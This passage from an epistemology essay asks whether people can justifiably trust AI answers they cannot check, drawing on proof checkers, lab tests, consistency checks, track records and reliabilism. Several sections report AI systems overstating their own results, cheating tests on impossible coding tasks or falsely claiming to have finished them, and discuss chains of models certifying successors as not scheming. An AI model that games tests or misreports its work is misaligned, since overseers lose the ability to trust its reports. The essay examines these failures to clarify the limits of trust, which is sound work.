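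Human checking works well when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted the wording, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other statements are much longer. Lean's version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

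This is a reasonable argument, since a careless definition would probably have made such an intricate theorem false. But some wrong definitions would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal them. Even in mathematics, then, checking depends on people who can read and understand the question.

### Verified results and understood results

A proof can pass every check and still leave mathematicians with no idea why the theorem is true. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. That summer, Universiteit Leiden (2026) had quoted another Fields medallist, Peter Scholze, as saying that mathematical research aims at human understanding.

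In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading an AI-written proof in his own field. It explained routine preparation at length, then introduced the crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. He writes that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians should hold themselves to a standard by which he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

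Friedman is right that someone who accepts a Lean certificate takes something on trust, but what they trust is the checker and the people who read the statement. People can therefore still check a theorem that no one has explained, and mathematicians' failure to understand it doesn't support step 1. Understanding still matters to step 1, because if AI systems go on to develop mathematics with new concepts that no person has learned, people will lose the ability to tell whether a formal statement expresses anything they wanted to know.

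### Testing predictions

Outside mathematics, people often test an AI's output by acting on it and observing the result. They rely on perception, helped by instruments, and do not need to understand how the AI reached its answer.

Laboratories can still check AI protein designs by testing them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models could design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, a first step towards some kinds of drug. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the chemical sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported the results in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. In a second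 experiment, GPT-6 rewrote parts of existing antibodies, an easier task, and 128 of 182 sequences bound.

Laboratory tests can make a model useful even when nine in ten of its protein designs fail, an error rate that would normally justify little trust. Researchers who order 322 proteins and keep the 35 that work don't need to trust the model at all. They can also guard against wishful thinking by testing blind. When the testing company Adaptyv measured proteins that Anthropic's Claude models had designed, it received them anonymised and did not know which model had made which.

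An experiment can confirm only the claim it tests. A protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful as a medicine, and finding that out takes years of trials. Early tests are less informative when the consequences that matter are further removed from what people can measure now. People cannot check an AI by testing its predictions when the evidence is gone, when the result will come too late to matter, or when nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. For example, if a government follows an AI's economic advice and the economy grows, nobody can see how it would have done under a different policy.

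### Judgements without a quick test

Much expert work consists of judgements that can't be proved or checked early against results, such as which research project is worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test of this ability, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experts had labelled the better proposal in each pair, and AI models had to pick it. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

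With only 92 pairs, these numbers are rough. Sixty percent is about 55 pairs, and coin tosses would get at least that many right about one time in 25, so even the best result is only moderate evidence that the model could tell good proposals from bad ones. The rerun provides no evidence that newer models are better at this, even though models had by then become much better at tasks with checkable answers.

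A more basic problem is that the experts' opinions are the only standard. If the experts chose correctly in 80 percent of the pairs, a perfect judge would agree with them in 80 percent of the pairs. So would a judge who shared all their mistakes and also made a random slip in one pair out of five. The test can identify a model that is much worse than the experts, but not one that is much better.

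People can sometimes turn a judgement into a prediction by paying for an experiment. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments as they tried to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

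The models' own write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it could measure how well the methods worked. A reader with only the write-ups would have had to judge them by how convincing they sounded. People are in roughly the same position with a research proposal that nobody can afford to carry out.

### Looking for contradictions

If an AI gives two answers that cannot both be true, people can tell by reasoning alone that at least one is wrong, even when the subject is beyond them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). One of their subjects was chess, where computers had been far stronger than people for many years, so no human could say whether a program's assessment of a difficult position was right.

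People do know the rules of chess, though, and the rules have symmetries. If there are no pawns on the board and castling is no longer possible, a position and its mirror image are equivalent, so a program should assess them equally. Fluri and colleagues found cases in which a superhuman program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. They found similar faults in language models of the time. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse over the years, although a record can only stay the same or improve.

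We can also use an inconsistency to work out the minimum size of an error. Suppose a program gives White a 90 percent chance of winning in one position and a 20 percent chance in its mirror image. The true chance is the same in both, so the two errors add up to at least 70 percentage points, and at least one assessment must be off by 35 or more. We know this without knowing the true chance or which assessment is worse.

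The method cannot establish that a source is reliable. A program that called every position a draw would always give the same verdict on a position and its mirror image. Likewise, the historians could ask their AI about the crop disease in a hundred ways and get consistent answers, as they would from anyone who had made up a careful story. Comparing answers from several models has the same weakness if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

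In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent probabilities also tended to be more accurate once the real outcomes were known. They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could be sure of making from a forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and the chance of no rain at 60 percent, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, where the winning bet pays one dollar. The trader collects $1.20, pays out one dollar whatever the weather, and keeps 20 cents.

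That makes consistency a useful sign, but researchers could discover the connection only because those events eventually happened. Extending the connection to questions that never get an answer requires a further assumption, which consistency alone can't support.

### Too costly to check, or impossible

Claims are most likely to be uncheckable when the search for contradictions is the only one of these methods that applies to them. Examples include explanations of past events that left few traces and claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. People who have to act on forecasts about the distant future can't check them, though later generations may be able to. Judgements of quality or importance are often uncheckable too, because there may be no result that everyone would accept as settling them. Claims that use concepts no human has mastered might also be uncheckable.

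Being unable to check a claim is different from not understanding the process that produced it. In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all this, given the kind of being they are. The process that produced the VP ≠ VNP proofs is opaque to everyone, but people can still check the proofs. A historian, on the other hand, might estimate the population of a vanished city by multiplying the number of houses by five. Everyone can follow that calculation, but there may be no way to find out whether the estimate is right.

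Humphreys distinguishes what someone does not know from what they could never know. Similarly, some claims take too much work to check, while others are impossible to check. The difference matters because the work required can shrink. Hales writes that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. AI has made more of mathematics checkable without requiring people to trust AI, because the proof checker's kernel still has to accept the proof.

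If a claim can be checked but the check is too expensive, the AI that made it is not a basic source in Alston's sense, because anyone with enough money could get an argument that doesn't rely on the AI. People who cannot pay still lack that evidence, and for many AI outputs that will be most people. The abandoned city may or may not be a case of this kind. Archaeologists could dig for diseased grain if someone paid the fortune it would take to drain the reservoir, but no amount of money would make that check possible if the water has already destroyed the grain.

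## Whether an earlier track record can vouch for uncheckable outputs

According to step 2 of the argument, once an AI's outputs in some domain are uncheckable, any good argument for its reliability there has to use those outputs. The main objection is that people can first test the AI on questions they can answer, and then trust it on questions they can't. Astronomers came to trust the telescope in this way. People can't test perception without relying on it, so if this method works for AI, then AI can have the independent vindication that perception lacks.

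### Galileo's telescope

In 1610, Galileo had to persuade people that the points of light he saw near Jupiter were moons and not artefacts of his telescope, though nobody could go there to check. The philosopher Philip Kitcher reconstructed Galileo's reasoning in *Real Realism* and named it the Galilean strategy. Galileo pointed the telescope at distant buildings, and anyone could walk closer and confirm what it had shown. People who saw this in Venice did not worry that the telescope would fail in London.

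They did worry about the sky, which they thought was a separate and unchanging realm. Galileo answered by showing that the telescope let ordinary people see details that only the sharp-eyed could see unaided, including some in the sky. He also catalogued changes in the sky, which weakened the case for treating it as a separate realm.

Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, sets out a strengthened version of the argument:

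1. The method gives correct answers on matters people can check independently, right up to the vague boundary with matters they can't.
2. The current reasons for thinking that this boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken.
3. There is a significant positive reason to think that the method's success carries over to matters people can't check.
4. Therefore, the method gives correct answers on those matters too.

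Magnus added the third premise because having no reason to expect failure is different from having a reason to expect success. He thinks it is fairly easy to give such a reason for instruments. A microscope is the same object, used in the same way, whether someone is looking at the date on a penny or at a single-celled organism. Scientific theories are harder to defend this way because they aren't made of anything, so no shared material connects the theories people can check with those they can't.

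An AI model is like the microscope in that the same file of numbers produces every answer. But a lens bends all light according to the same few laws, while a model may draw on quite different things it has learned to answer different questions. Even simple software can fail in new circumstances. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but on the new rocket's flight path, one number grew too large for the space the software gave it. The engineers had not adequately checked whether the software's good record applied to the new rocket.

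### A thousand answers

Suppose an AI system gives historians 1,000 answers about the ancient world, and they can check only 200 of them. They find that 196 of those, or 98 percent, are right. The system's overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 19.6 percent, if the other 800 answers are all wrong, to 99.6 percent, if they are all right. The track record alone can't narrow that range, because the historians would have the same results however many of the unchecked answers were right.

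To narrow the range, the historians have to assume that the checked answers represent the unchecked ones. Pollsters can justify a similar assumption by choosing people at random. If the historians had chosen their 200 answers at random, they could be fairly confident overall accuracy was between about 95 and 99 percent. But a random draw would sometimes pick an answer they can't check. They checked these 200 because evidence had survived, and the system probably learned more about places that left more evidence. Checking more answers of the same kind wouldn't help. With 196,000 right out of 200,000 checked and another 800,000 unchecked, the range would still run from 19.6 to 99.6 percent.

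Unchecked answers aren't necessarily worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, reports that an automatic checker could certify 23 percent of the claims in a sample, with over 90 percent precision. Most of the claims it could not certify were still traceable to the experiments. But those claims could be compared with experimental records, and the historians have no similar records for their 800 answers.

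### What could support the assumption

A theory of how an instrument works can show where its track record stops applying. Lecture notes from NYU on the history of thermometers give the example of mercury, which Joseph Adam Braun saw frozen in St Petersburg in 1759–60. Mercury shrinks as it freezes, so a mercury thermometer with an excellent record in ordinary weather can read far too low in extreme cold. In 1781–82, Thomas Hutchins placed a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury at Fort Albany. The mercury in the cylinder froze first, so the thermometer could still measure mercury's freezing point.

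Nobody has a comparable theory of where a language model's answers stop being reliable. Without one, a good test score is weak evidence of how a model will do on new kinds of question, because models that do equally well on a test can behave very differently in use.

Knowing how developers trained a model could help support the assumption that a good record on checkable outputs carries over to uncheckable ones, but some of what people know about training counts against it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using AI for AI safety research, argues that if developers train a system on human approval, its remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers can spot 90, and training removes 81 of those 90. The reviewers see a tenfold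 drop, from 90 mistakes to 9, but 19 actually remain, including ten that they can't spot.

Developers can also check whether success carries over by training a model on one kind of question and testing it on another. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) did this with easy and hard questions and found that training on either gave only limited benefits on the other. Its main results come from a model that is small by current standards, so larger ones may do better. Such experiments can only use questions with known answers, so a model that does well on hard questions of this kind might still do badly on uncheckable ones.

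Delayed outcomes avoid this problem. The historians could seal their 800 unchecked answers and wait. If a drought later exposed 40 of the sites and the system was right about 38 of them, that would be much better evidence than the original record, because nobody could have checked those 40 answers when they were sealed. It would still be weak evidence of the system's accuracy on sites where all traces are gone for good. The company might also have replaced the model by then, in which case the record would apply only to the old one.

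Step 2 is therefore false wherever theory, training or later events give people a good reason to extend the record to answers they can't check. Such reasons are easiest to find when those answers closely resemble the tested ones. The historians have very little reason to extend the record to the answer about the city under the reservoir.

### Models that certify other models

People who can no longer check AI systems themselves could ask a model they have tested to certify a more capable one, which could then certify the next. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, in which each AI agent provides evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to assess it.

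A chain with many links can be weak even if each link is strong. If each link independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all the links in a five-link chain are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. That chance falls to about 60 percent with ten links and about 36 percent with 20. If any link is broken, the chain no longer gives a good reason to trust the last model, though the model may still be reliable.

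If the links are not independent, the chance that all five are sound could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. It is highest when the links are either all sound or all faulty, but then later models would be unlikely to detect an earlier mistake because they would be faulty too.

People also have to establish the 95 percent figure. For the first link, they can estimate it by planting errors and seeing whether the certifying model finds them. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes such a test. Two AI models assessed six sound dossiers of evidence and 24 altered versions, each with one of four kinds of visible defect, such as an out-of-date snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 30 dossiers. A simple program with fixed rules for the four kinds of defect rejected every altered version. The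 models were small, and stronger ones may do better, but a certificate from a model that approves everything is no evidence. People could discover that the models had missed every defect only because they knew which dossiers were defective.

A certificate can also become invalid when the system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can guarantee in advance that a system which modifies itself will remain a correct supervisor. Certifying each stage separately therefore never produces a lasting certificate. This rules out a general guarantee, but people could still have good evidence about a particular model, especially one that does not change after testing.

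### When a chain becomes bootstrapping

In Vogel's example, a driver named Roxanne believes her petrol gauge day after day and then takes its perfect record as evidence that it is reliable. This is known as bootstrapping, and the record would have been perfect even if the gauge had been stuck on "full". Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses such cases as "no-lose" investigations, which cannot count against the source. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI models, which cannot detect their consistent errors by verifying their own answers.

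Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that she goes wrong on the first day, because she should not believe the gauge without already having reason to think it is reliable. Barnett thinks it is hard to defend the alternative view that she may believe the gauge each day but may not conclude that it is reliable. If she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, it follows that the gauge was right. If she is justified in believing that it was right every time, it would be odd for her to remain undecided whether it is reliable.

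Anyone who thinks that uncheckable AI outputs are justified by default faces the same difficulty. They must either let users build a favorable track record from the AI's own answers or explain which step in building it is illegitimate. Defenders of default trust in perception face this difficulty too, so it doesn't count against AI alone. Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning would block the objection without ruling out all such reasoning. One sensible restriction would be to count only tests that the source could fail.

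A chain of models isn't necessarily bootstrapping. Magnus points out that scientists can check an electron microscope against an optical one, up to the limits of optical magnification. Similarly, people could test model A on chemistry questions, including its ability to spot wrong answers, and then let A grade model B on more questions of the same kind. The evidence for B would come partly from A, which people had already tested themselves.

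Now suppose that B grades model C's explanations of why ancient cities emptied. Nobody has tested B on such questions, so the only evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones comes from B and other models. The chain becomes bootstrapping at this link, even though people started it. We can check for this by setting aside all AI output about the uncheckable domain and asking whether the remaining evidence is a good reason to trust the last model there.

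*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes the stricter view that using one language model to judge another is circular and that a stronger judge would not help. This is too strict for A's grading of B, since people had tested A at that task. But it is right about B's grading of C, because somebody or something still has to show that a more capable judge's judgements in that domain are true.

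Agreement between models does not show that their outputs are correct. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested automated checks for rules in the EU's AI Act against the verdicts of an AI judge. Checks that agreed with the judge on some cases also tended to agree with it on new ones, but this showed only that they could predict the judge's verdicts.

### Reliable but unsafe

Even if a track record carries over, it might not be enough for knowledge. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, gives accurate information with high probability. He argues that trusting it is still not a route to knowledge because it is unsafe. In epistemology, an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur, which is unrelated to AI safety.

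Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but its opening is never safe. He makes the same point about belief with a lottery ticket. If you believe your ticket has lost just because the odds are long, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. You can know this by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

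Pritchard thinks AI answers are like the belief about the ticket. AI systems sometimes invent facts and even the sources for them, and usually withdraw these claims as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign that they are indifferent to truth, rather than confused or trying to deceive. He also mentions image systems that describe one picture correctly but get another badly wrong, even though the two look the same to people. He argues that if such small changes can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even the right answers could easily have been wrong.

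The withdrawals are weak evidence of indifference, since a model trained to please its users may back down whether or not it was right. Some recent errors also look more like carelessness than indifference. *Beyond fabrication* concerns numbers that AI research agents attributed to the wrong experiment, and suggests that inserting numbers directly from the results files instead of retyping them would prevent most of these mistakes.

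Other evidence from 2026 supports Pritchard. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Both companies have since released newer models, but these results show that a model that is useful on ordinary tasks can behave very differently on tasks it can't do. A user who can't tell whether a task is possible would have trouble noticing the change.

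Pritchard's parachute example also suggests how an AI system could be safe. Parachutists carry a second chute so that the failure of the first would not easily stop them from landing safely. An AI system that releases a proof only after Lean's kernel has accepted it has a similar backup. Even if the model is as careless as Pritchard thinks, a false proof could not easily get through. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with AI when they have independent support for its answers, and his objection applies only to people who simply trust it. His argument is strongest for uncheckable outputs because they have no such backup.

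Perception is also unsafe in some conditions. Someone who identifies a distant bird in fog could easily be wrong, but people can still know by sight that there is a goldfinch on the windowsill in daylight. In the same way, an AI that invents details about an obscure poet may still be a safe source for the capital of France. Pritchard needs to show that an AI could easily be wrong in the particular kind of answer someone is relying on, and a general tendency to make things up does not establish that. But people can usually tell when fog makes their eyesight unreliable, while AI errors are harder to anticipate because a false answer often looks just like a true one.

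The historians' belief about the crop disease is safe if the AI's answer is true and the system would not easily have given a false one, whether or not anyone can confirm this. Even if Pritchard is right that the historians don't know why the city emptied, they could still reasonably think crop disease is the most likely explanation, just as it is reasonable to expect a lottery ticket to lose.

### Rare but serious errors

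A high success rate can also hide a few terrible mistakes. Durán discusses Paul Humphreys's objection that a single outrageous error can be enough to stop us calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. If a facial recognition system almost always identifies the right suspect but once picks out an innocent person, that one error could, on Humphreys's view, be reason enough to stop trusting it.

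A modest track record is unlikely to reveal such errors. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in every 1,000 answers, there is about an 82 percent chance that 200 randomly chosen answers will include none. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the success rate we should demand depends on the stakes. Two hundred good answers might be enough for someone choosing a film, but not for a police officer using a robot to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. They also argue that reliability is a property of the person and the computer together. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an expert may treat this as a good guess, while a beginner may take it as certain.

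Durán is a reliabilist, meaning he thinks a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He agrees that the objection is serious but proposes several ways to keep trusting an algorithm after a grave error. Users can run it again under similar conditions, and if the error does not recur, they may attribute it to bad luck. If the algorithm fails only in new conditions, as a facial recognition system might when people start wearing masks, users can suspend their trust until the old conditions return, the way we do with eyesight in fog. If the grounds for trusting the algorithm turn out to be poor, users should adopt better ones.

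Some errors arise because nobody thought of a relevant fact. A system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes letting doctors and other experts debate and overrule such outputs.

These remedies are sensible for outputs that people can check, but each requires someone to notice that something has gone wrong. The patient's doctors could have looked at her medical history. If the historians ran their AI again and got the same answer about the city, they would learn that the answer was repeatable, but not whether it was a mistake. Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case, and uncheckable outputs are the clearest example.

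### How a tested source can become basic

An AI system whose reliability people once confirmed independently can still become basic in the circularity sense in a domain that this evidence does not cover. Its record on checkable questions is still good evidence of its reliability on those questions. But if theory, knowledge of its training and delayed outcomes all fail to connect that record to the new domain, any otherwise good argument that it is reliable there will have to use its own outputs or those of other AI systems whose reliability needs the same support.

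The old record still seems to count for something, since a system that gets 98 percent of checkable questions right is surely a better bet than one that gets 50 percent right. But a source can have some outside support and still be basic, as long as that support falls short of a good argument that the source is reliable. The system may therefore become basic gradually. It might be well supported on questions close to the tested ones, doubtful on questions a little further out and basic beyond that. The change can also be reversed if someone finds a new way to check.

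Becoming basic in this way doesn't give the system default standing, and its history differs from that of perception. People may know roughly where their outside tests of AI stop, whereas they never had outside tests of perception that worked up to some point and then ran out. That alone is not a reason for doubt, since a thermometer that nobody has tried in extreme cold may work well there. But if people also know that training has mostly removed the mistakes they could see, they have a specific reason to expect more mistakes where they can't see them. The system's earlier success cannot remove this defeater, because such training would produce a good record whether or not the uncheckable outputs were reliable.

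## Reliability, habit and trust that comes before evidence

Nobody has shown that perception is reliable without relying on perception, yet most philosophers think that people are justified in believing what they see. According to step 4 of the argument, people would also be justified in believing an AI that was basic in the circularity sense, if it shared perception's relevant features. So it matters which feature of perception justifies believing what one sees. It may be that perception is reliable, or that relying on it is a deeply entrenched practice that nothing has discredited. It may also be that people have to trust something before they can weigh evidence at all, and their senses are among the first things they trust.

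### If reliability is enough

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that this view fits most people's judgements about ordinary cases. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true beliefs and seem to justify them, while guesswork and wishful thinking do neither. Goldman left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half.

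He had one rule for beliefs that come directly from a process such as seeing, and another for beliefs drawn from other beliefs. A belief drawn from others is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process usually leads from truths to truths. Believing what an AI has written falls under this second rule. A historian sees on the screen that the AI has answered "crop disease", and concludes that crop disease emptied the city. Eyesight justifies her belief about what the AI answered. Her belief about the city is justified if the AI's answers to such questions are usually true, whether or not anyone knows that they are.

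If Goldman is right, a reliable AI would justify beliefs from its first day of use, even about matters we can't check. Many philosophers think this is too generous, largely because of thought experiments about two imaginary people.

Laurence BonJour invented the first, a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, without having had a vision or heard a voice. BonJour thinks that Norman is not justified in believing this.

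In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon operates on Mr Truetemp and, without telling him, implants a tiny thermometer connected to a device that generates thoughts. Truetemp now keeps having accurate thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled that the subject comes to mind so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea whether such thoughts are correct. Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists this case among the standard objections to the theory.

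Goldman later offered one reliabilist reply, suggesting that people judge such cases by consulting mental lists of good and bad processes compiled from track records. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's bad list, so Norman's belief seems unjustified to them even when they are told his power is reliable. This explains the reaction but does not show that it is mistaken. It also suggests that people's first reactions to AI may depend on whether it reminds them of a well-read colleague or an oracle.

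Jack Lyons accepts that reliability is not enough to justify a belief that doesn't come from inference. He thinks the belief must also come from a "primal system", one whose workings the person cannot follow by introspection and which developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight meets both conditions. Lyons points out that readers probably imagine Norman acquiring his power suddenly, from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. Truetemp's implant did arrive suddenly, so it fails the second condition.

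### An implant that answers questions

Suppose the surgeon implants an AI instead of a thermometer. When a historian with this implant wonders why the city emptied, she finds herself convinced that it was crop disease, without having read anything.

This changes little for Goldman. Her belief falls under his first rule instead of his second, but it is still justified only if the AI is usually right. She can no longer misread an answer, but she also can't ignore one that looks wrong, so she loses the advantage that discerning users have in Iizuka's model. The loss is smaller for answers that users can't check, because they are bad at telling which of those are right.

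The historian may also lose track of where her beliefs came from. Suppose she formed 500 beliefs about the ancient world last March, 50 of them through the implant, and then learns that the implant was faulty that month. If she had read the answers on a screen, she could find those 50 and withdraw them. Because she can't tell which they are, she has to doubt hundreds of good beliefs or keep the bad ones.

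The position of the historian with the implant looks even worse if justification requires evidence as well as reliability. She can cite only her own conviction, while someone who reads an answer can at least cite the fact that the AI gave it, and perhaps the reasons it offered. In a survey of the field, Beddor describes combining reliabilism with views that require evidence as a promising way to deal with reliabilism's problems.

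The best argument on her side is that perception also works by producing convictions, and people were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. A child who grew up with the implant would learn to use it much as she learned to use her eyes, and it might then meet Lyons's second condition. After twenty years she might think about the device no more often than other people think about their inner ears, and it would be hard to insist that she was still in Norman's position.

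But someone who had lived with the original thermometer implant for years would seem better off than Truetemp largely because he could check his thoughts about the temperature. He would think that it was freezing, then feel cold and see ice on the puddles. Within a few weeks he would have good evidence that these thoughts were accurate. Much of what integration adds is this agreement with other sources of belief, and the historian has no other source to confirm her conviction about the city. She could argue that the implant is right about things she can check, but that raises again the problem of extending a track record to questions she can't check.

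### Two teams of historians

Reliabilism has an awkward consequence for people who can't check an AI's answers. Suppose two teams of historians use AI systems that look alike and answer in the same confident style. On questions the teams can't check, the first team's AI is right 95 percent of the time and the second team's 30 percent, but neither team can discover this. According to reliabilism, only the first team's beliefs are justified, although both teams were equally careful and could give the same reasons for what they believe.

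A similar problem arises for perception. If a demon deceived people by giving them experiences just like ours, their perceptual beliefs would be false, but many philosophers think those people would be as justified as we are. One reliabilist reply is that "reliable" can mean reliable in our world. The demon's victims believe what they seem to see, which is a reliable process here, so they are justified in that sense. This reply doesn't show that the second team is justified, because its AI is unreliable in our world. Other philosophers deny that the victims are justified but grant that their beliefs have some lesser merit. That seems true of the second team as well, since it may be reasoning well from bad information.

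Reliabilism therefore supports step 4 for the first team, as long as the AI shares perception's reliability, but the team's members can't tell that they are on it.

### The crystal ball

Alston made a similar complaint in 1993 about his own defence of circular arguments. If perception is reliable, its track record can show that it is, but he pointed out that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. Suppose a gazer sees in the ball that a ship will sink, and later looks into the ball again to check whether it did. After a thousand checks, the ball may have a perfect record. People ask whether a source is reliable so that they can tell good sources from bad ones, and this test can't help them because a bad source can also pass it.

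Self-graded tests can still catch some errors. Goldman noted that if vision were wrong at random, people would notice the many contradictions it produced. They might not notice if it were wrong systematically.

Alston therefore looked for a different kind of reason to rely on perception. He argued that it is reasonable to continue with practices that are "firmly rooted in our lives". People can't investigate any question without some way of forming beliefs, and they can't stop believing altogether. They would gain nothing by replacing their established practices, because they couldn't defend the new ones without circularity either.

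He used this idea to defend the practice of forming beliefs about God on the basis of religious experience. *The Argument for Practical Rationality* presents his view that taking part in a practice is provisionally rational if the practice is socially established. It is rational all things considered if the practice has no severe conflicts, internally or with other practices, and there is no other good reason to think it unreliable. Participants must also be able to correct one another. According to Internet Infidels, they do this by checking new beliefs against background beliefs, which come mostly from the practice itself. The case for a practice is stronger if it supports itself in some significant way, as perception does by helping people predict and control events.

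The gazer fails these conditions if beliefs about ships formed by looking into the ball contradict the shipping news. But if the people who read the fate of the dead in tea leaves had done so for centuries, had rules for settling disputes between readers and made no claims about anything else, nothing would discredit their practice. By Alston's conditions, it would be at least provisionally rational for them to continue.

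This is less alarming than it sounds, because Alston was defending only the *practical* rationality of taking part, which can be reasonable even if nothing indicates that the resulting beliefs are true. *Practical and Epistemic Justification* breaks his argument into steps and rejects the inference that if it is practically rational to engage in a practice, it is epistemically rational to regard the practice as reliable. A sceptic could accept the first claim and deny the second. By 2005, Alston had given up the practical argument.

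### What wide use would add

AI would begin at a disadvantage on this view. Alston wrote that "newcomers will have to prove themselves" (quoted in Adams 1994, *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*). Adams agrees that people can be rational only through practices learned from others, but he puts less weight on whether a practice is socially established. An AI can't prove itself on questions whose answers can't be checked. But it could stop being a newcomer if people kept consulting it for three generations, and by then everyone might have forgotten that it had never passed a test.

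When mistakes hurt people, a source's long and widespread use is plausibly evidence that it is reliable. People who misjudge the distance to a cliff edge, for example, soon find out. But suppose one AI is right about vanished cities 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. A false belief about why a city emptied hurts nobody, so the users of the second AI have no more reason to give it up than the users of the first. Survival is therefore no evidence that either practice is reliable, just as it is no evidence for astrology, which has survived for more than two thousand years.

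Wide use would produce much better evidence about checkable questions, since more users would catch more mistakes, but it would add little about uncheckable ones. If a thousand people look out of the window and see a goldfinch, each has looked separately, whereas a thousand people who ask the same AI about the city may all be reading the same answer.

It also means little that nothing has discredited the AI's uncheckable answers, because hardly anything could. Wide use would certainly make AI hard to stop using. Schools and archives might be organised around it, and a historian who refused to consult it might be unable to do her job. That would be a good practical reason to keep using it, but it wouldn't make the answer about crop disease any more likely to be true.

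### Trust before evidence

Reliabilists and Alston both look for something about perception that makes it reasonable to rely on. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) thinks this is the wrong way round. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes in *On Certainty*, where he observed that people can investigate some things only if they leave others unquestioned. A geologist can't treat a fossil as evidence of what lived a million years ago unless she takes for granted that the Earth existed then. Wittgenstein compared such propositions to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn.

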